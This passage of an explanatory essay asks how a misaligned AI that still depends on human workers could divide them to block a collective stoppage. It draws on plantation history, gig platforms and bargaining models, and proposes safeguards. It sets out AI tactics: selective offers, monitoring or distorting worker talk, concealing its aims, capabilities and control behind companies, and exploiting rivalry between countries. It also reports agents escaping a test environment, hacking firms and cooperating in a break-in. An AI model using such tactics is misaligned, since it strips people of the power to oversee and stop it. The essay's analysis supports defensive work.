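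Agents can be persistent employers, however. A WIRED reporter earned nothing in two days on the site, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing material, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

Workers on RentAHuman would find it hard to organize. Clients can browse profiles by place and skill, but the home page mentions no forum or other way for workers to talk to each other. Workers often have to reveal more than their clients do. In May, clients asked for proof of identity in 31 percent of the real tasks. JURIST also points out that an agent could divide a client's project, such as learning someone's daily routine, into many harmless-looking errands and give each to a different stranger. The article doesn't claim that this has happened on the site. People who each did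 one errand wouldn't know that they shared an employer or whom to approach about a strike.

So far these workers have little collective bargaining power for anyone to undermine. The typical listing in February had 29 applicants, and many of the best-known jobs involved holding up a sign in public. A client whose workers all refused would lose some publicity, whereas a planter whose workers all refused could lose a year's crop.

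## How could an AI that needs human workers play them against one another?

AI systems would keep running if everyone on RentAHuman refused to hold up signs. Some researchers worry about a later period, when AI systems are far more capable than today's but still can't build or repair the machines they run on. An AI that depended on human workers for this would have the planter's problem, because it could replace any one worker but not all of them.

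The scenario assumes a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It also assumes that the AI has already gained influence, for example by controlling money, running companies or advising governments, but still needs people to make chips, run power stations, put up buildings and repair equipment. Finally, it assumes that the AI can plan far enough ahead to see that these people could stop it if they acted together. No known system meets all these conditions. The history of planters and employers is evidence about the incentives such a system would face, but not about whether anyone will build one.

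### Years of work under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) write in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, that AI will probably automate thinking before physical work. They expect a period in between when AI systems direct human manual workers. People might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that software could watch them work and tell them how to do it better. They guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and the manual workforce might double as people left office jobs.

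Manual workers would matter more than ever as a group, but each might be easier to replace. If software can guide a newcomer through a repair, the employer no longer needs any particular electrician. Davidson and Hadshar suggest in a footnote that having AI direct workers could make them more interchangeable, though they also think manual wages might rise.

An AI stops depending on human workers when machines can do all the necessary work, including making more machines. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is plausible that an AI population could survive and grow without humans within five to ten years. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says that if a plague killed everyone, such AI systems could keep the power plants running, repair whatever broke and mine new materials.

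Others stress how much there is to replace. In the personal blog post *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng points out that every advanced chip depends on machines that only ASML makes, and that ASML needs more than 5,000 suppliers.

Much also depends on how fast robots multiply. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots building robots, with plenty of AI to direct them, could double in about a year. Growing from 4 million factory robots to over a billion takes eight doublings, which would take 48 years at the recent rate and eight at the faster one. It would take only about five years if the growth rate itself doubled after every three doublings, which is within the range they think likely.

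An AI might need far fewer than that. If it only had to keep its own computers running, it could use existing chips and spare parts for some years while it built more robots. Human help would also remain useful after the AI stopped needing it. In a separate post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage, well after AI first becomes self-sufficient, at which people would be "worse than useless" at physical tasks. Between those two points, a strike could slow an AI down but not threaten its survival.

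### Does being needed protect people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. The argument doesn't require an AI with hostile aims, because companies and governments that replace people simply because machines are cheaper also lose a reason to look after them.

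Caribbean slavery shows the limits of this protection. Planters couldn't do without their workers, yet deaths on Cunyngham's plantation far outnumbered births. Hawaii's sugar workers were just as necessary in 1909 as in 1946, but they won a contract only when they could stop nearly every plantation at once.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a bargaining model in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Without human help, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could, so if it doesn't care about people, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to get their help. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can give them more than that only while θ is below 0.75.

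An AI with enough bargaining power gives people only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is higher. Mohseni also finds that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have without a deal, however much the AI depends on them.

Suppose an AI's output is worth 100 a year if somebody maintains its power plant and 40 if nobody does. Any one of three towns could supply a maintenance crew that could earn 5 elsewhere. If one town asks for 30, another will offer to do it for 20, and the price falls to just above 5. If the towns bargain together, they can ask for anything up to 60, and splitting the gain evenly with the AI would bring them 32.5. The AI needs the work equally in both cases, and it doesn't have to bribe or threaten anyone to bring the price down.

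### Offers made to one person at a time

An AI that needs human workers would have the same reason to make selective offers as the owner of the ten-operator plant. Like a ride-hailing company, it could base them on records of each person's behavior. After directing someone's work for a year, it might also know how they reacted to a bonus and perhaps how badly they needed money. It could negotiate with thousands of people at once.

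Hawaii's planters paid workers unequally to keep them divided, but the idea that software could work out the lowest pay each person would accept is more speculative. Even Uber's pay in Britain seems to depend mostly on the trip rather than the driver.

An AI could also offer workers things that no planter could, such as companionship. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. In Dal Bó's model, bribes cost more when people fear losing their neighbors' good opinion. Someone who confided mostly in an AI might care less what the neighbors thought, and so accept a smaller bribe. This is only a guess, and nobody seems to have tested whether AI companions make people less loyal to their coworkers.

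### When nobody knows who the employer is

Software that directs work also controls much of what workers know about each other. The phone that coaches an electrician can also record what the electrician says at lunch. An AI that translated for crews from several countries would have the same kind of influence as Sakamaki, the interpreter at Olaa. If it translated honestly, though, it would remove the language barrier that some planters had relied on and could help workers unite.

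Cason and Mui's experiments are good evidence that communication helps people resist, and Amazon has already monitored its drivers' private groups. The idea that an AI could monitor or distort the conversations of a whole workforce is speculation.

Workers might not know that they shared an employer. Suppose one company makes chips, another runs a power station and a third builds data centers. Each has human managers and its own disputes over pay. An AI might control all three through investments and contracts, while the workers had no reason to think they served the same system. They would have no common grievance and would not know how many of them would have to stop work to affect that system. By contrast, the sepoys knew that the East India Company had cut their allowances, and Rwandan farmers knew which chief had ordered the whipping.

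There is some evidence for this today, since workers on RentAHuman couldn't reliably tell whether a person or a program had hired them. But those jobs were tiny. A system that bought chips, land and electricity on a large scale would leave records that journalists, tax officials and competitors could read. Secrecy would also prevent the system from building its own reputation for keeping promises or punishing strikers, although it could use the reputations of the companies it controlled.

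### People who profit from the arrangement

A dependent AI would probably need fewer intermediaries than a planter did. In ride-hailing and delivery, software already does much of what plantation drivers did. The AI would still need people to do what software can't or what the law reserves for humans, such as owning property, signing contracts and commanding police. La Boétie's chain of millions might shrink to a few thousand executives, officials and guards. Rewarding them would cost less, but fewer people would have something to lose if the AI fell.

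The AI would have an obvious reason to favor workers whose skills were especially hard to replace. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs humans at all, even though the AI doesn't care about them. The rest of the population loses out much earlier. The few thousand engineers who could keep chip factories running might therefore do very well for years and see little reason to join anyone else's strike.

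The drivers of Barbados changed sides when freedom seemed close. An AI's favorites might do the same once they realized it would soon not need them. Suppose a manager with 30 years left to live gets 10 a year from the AI while it needs managers and 1 a year after that. If people regained control, the manager would get 4 a year throughout, or 120 in total. Ignoring the risk of failure and any preference for getting money sooner, staying loyal pays more only if the AI will need the manager for over ten years. An AI that expected robots to replace its favorites in five years would have to hide this from them or find a way to bind itself to keep paying them.

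### Rival companies and rival countries

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over military use of their models, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the US government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

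Nearly 900 people eventually signed, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Hvylya, relaying a report in The Atlantic, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already negotiating when he said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

The government in this case was run by people and divided companies rather than workers, but a dependent AI could use a similar rivalry between countries. If one government cut off the AI's supply of electricity or chips, that country would lose jobs and investment, and another could gain them by keeping the AI supplied. At least at first, the AI would be Simmel's rejoicing third, benefiting from a rivalry it didn't have to start.

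An AI that depended on the rivals' labor would also have reason to keep them from going to war with each other. As robots took over the work, the AI would become more like Kenkel's ruler with a mine and would have less to lose from such a war. Whether an AI could influence countries this way is speculation, and governments have many other reasons to compete or make peace.

### What disunity does to a movement's chances

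*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and a movement that wants to allow it. The model gives a simple estimate of the harm caused by division, but it does not describe workers on whom an AI depends. Many of the people in it are losing their jobs, and it does not include the power to stop work.

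Each side spreads its total strength evenly over its parts. They fight one battle at a time, part against part, and the odds in each battle equal the ratio of the two parts' strengths. A movement in *m* parts loses the conflict once it has lost *m* more battles than it has won. It wins if it gets *n* battles ahead of an opponent in *n* parts. If the opponent's total strength is *s* times the movement's, the odds against winning any one battle are *r* = *sm*/*n*. The movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is

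(1 − r^m)/(1 − r^(m+n)),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *r* is 1. Against an opponent with only one part, this gives:

| Opponent's strength relative to the movement's | Movement united | In two parts | In four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Equal | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| Double | 33% | 24% | 12% |

Splitting in two helps slightly against a weak opponent, because the opponent has to beat each part separately, but staying united is better against an equal or stronger one.

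People will still unite only if it seems worth the trouble. Park and Tegmark assume that each member gives something up to join a larger coalition and benefits from victory only later. If two equal parts face an equally strong opponent, uniting raises their chance of winning from 43 to 50 percent. Uniting is then worthwhile only if victory is worth at least 14 times what they give up. People may therefore stay divided because they care little about the future or underestimate the threat. They may also think the movement will lose anyway, or expect to gain from its defeat.

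The history that Park and Tegmark cite offers only preliminary support for these predictions, and real movements don't split into equal parts that fight in turn. Park and Tegmark also distinguish people whom AI is already replacing from those whose turn will come later. That division would also matter to an AI that depends on human workers. If it automated one trade at a time, each trade would lose its leverage while the others were still well paid, so the workers with the strongest grievance would be those whose strike no longer had any effect.

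### Would it need to divide anyone?

An AI that depends on human workers might do better to pay them well than to divide them. If its direction raised output tenfold, it could triple everybody's wages and still have plenty left. Contented workers would have little reason to strike. Dividing them could reduce output, as it did among Kenya's flower packers, and if workers discovered the scheme, it could provoke the strike it was meant to prevent. An AI that expected to need people for decades would also want a reputation for keeping its word.

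Mohseni discusses two arguments that go further. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that peaceful trade is worth more to them than conflict. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

These are good reasons to think a dependent AI could be a decent employer for a while. But Mohseni points out that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. People who realize this may prefer to stop the AI early, even if a lasting bargain would be better for both sides. A misaligned AI might therefore pay its workers well and also make sure they couldn't unite later. Hawaii's planters did something similar after the strikes of 1909 and 1920, when they raised wages but didn't recognize a union.

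A competing company's AI system might expose these tactics, since doing so could win the company customers, and competition for workers would push up wages. But in Mohseni's model, competition can't raise humans' share above what their help adds, so this protection also disappears as the AI becomes independent of them.

Mohseni also considers AI systems that police each other. Suppose aligned systems leave people a tenth of their resources. If all the monitors are aligned, they catch 80 percent of misaligned systems and take half of what those systems have. The misaligned systems then die out if they start as less than three quarters of the population. If they start above that share, they take over because too few monitors are aligned. If aligned systems leave people three tenths, misaligned ones need only a quarter of the population to take over, because aligned systems now give up more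 of their resources.

The systems might also cooperate against people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into another company's systems. But the agents were all in one company's test, so this is weak evidence about whether competitors' systems would keep each other's secrets.

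People could also divide AI systems by helping some and not others. In Park and Tegmark's formula, a united movement's chance of beating an equally strong opponent rises from 50 to 75 percent if the opponent is split into four parts. Lo and Zhao describe how selective help might work. Copies of a system share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many at once. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helping people improves a system's chance of being restored after a fault. If people restore all systems equally, a system that used no resources to help them has an advantage.

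However, someone has to find out which systems deserve help, and everyone benefits from that work, even people who do none of it. Lo and Zhao find that selective help can die out for this reason. Even when people who check get some extra benefit, the practice survives only if enough people are already checking. People would therefore have to solve their own collective action problem before they could divide the AI systems.

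Finally, an AI with openly hostile aims might unite people against it, as the Romans united when Veii attacked. This is probably the best reason to doubt that such an AI could divide people for long once they knew what it wanted, but it also gives the AI a reason to hide its aims. Workers could disagree about the evidence, and an accusation of AI control might be false. Hawaii's planters called the 1920 strike a Japanese plot, and a future employer could similarly blame an AI for a strike that workers had organized themselves.

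### Keeping the power to stop

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

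In the letter, employees of competing companies spoke jointly. Each signer could see that hundreds of people at rival firms shared their worry, which helps with the coordination problem. But nobody promised to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it probably took less courage than opposing an employer. According to a count thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed.

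These employees may also lose their leverage early. The letter notes that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, while electricians and chip-factory technicians may stay necessary for longer. So the people most likely to recognize a misaligned AI may be unable to stop it, and would then need a way to warn the workers who can.

That requires communication channels that the employer's software doesn't run. The EU's directive makes platforms provide private ones, but workers who distrusted the platform's own software would need alternatives such as a union office, regular meetings or printed bulletins. An AI could easily pose as a coworker online, so workers would also need a way to confirm who was real. The channels would have to reach across trades and countries, because stopping work at one plant, like stopping work on one island in Hawaii, might achieve little.

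An agreement to insist on equal terms would make selective offers more expensive, provided that people could find out about private deals. Publishing everybody's pay would help them do so. The agreement could allow different wages for different jobs but require the same terms for the same work and ban bonuses for working during a stoppage.

People who object also need protection from being singled out, as Cason and Mui's experiment with hidden identities suggests. On the letter's first day, 267 of the signers were anonymous to the public. But anonymous signatures are easy to fake, so someone trustworthy has to check them. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the letter's signers as verified.

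Workers could also agree in advance on when they would stop, using a pledge that binds nobody until enough people have signed. Mohseni warns against basing this decision only on how capable an AI is, because every capable system would then have a reason to hide its abilities. Adding other conditions would be safer, such as a company refusing inspection or concealing who controls it. Mohseni also recommends tracking how much of the supply of chips, power and labor still depends on people, and making binding agreements while people can still stop the AI from becoming independent. *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that people can't strike against an AI that no longer needs their labor.

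That essay suggests giving everyone a piece of the cryptographic key that an AI would need to act on any order, so that no individual could block it but many people together could. If there were ten key holders and each order required seven pieces, any four holders could stop the AI. Like the owner of the plant, the AI would have to win over seven people to be sure of getting its way. The author admits not knowing how to make this work for a whole country. The scheme also wouldn't stop an AI that had found a way to run without the key.

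One group might also use any such power to extort everyone else, and a strike that shut down a power station could cut off homes and hospitals along with the AI. People would have to decide beforehand which data centers to disconnect and how to keep everything else running.
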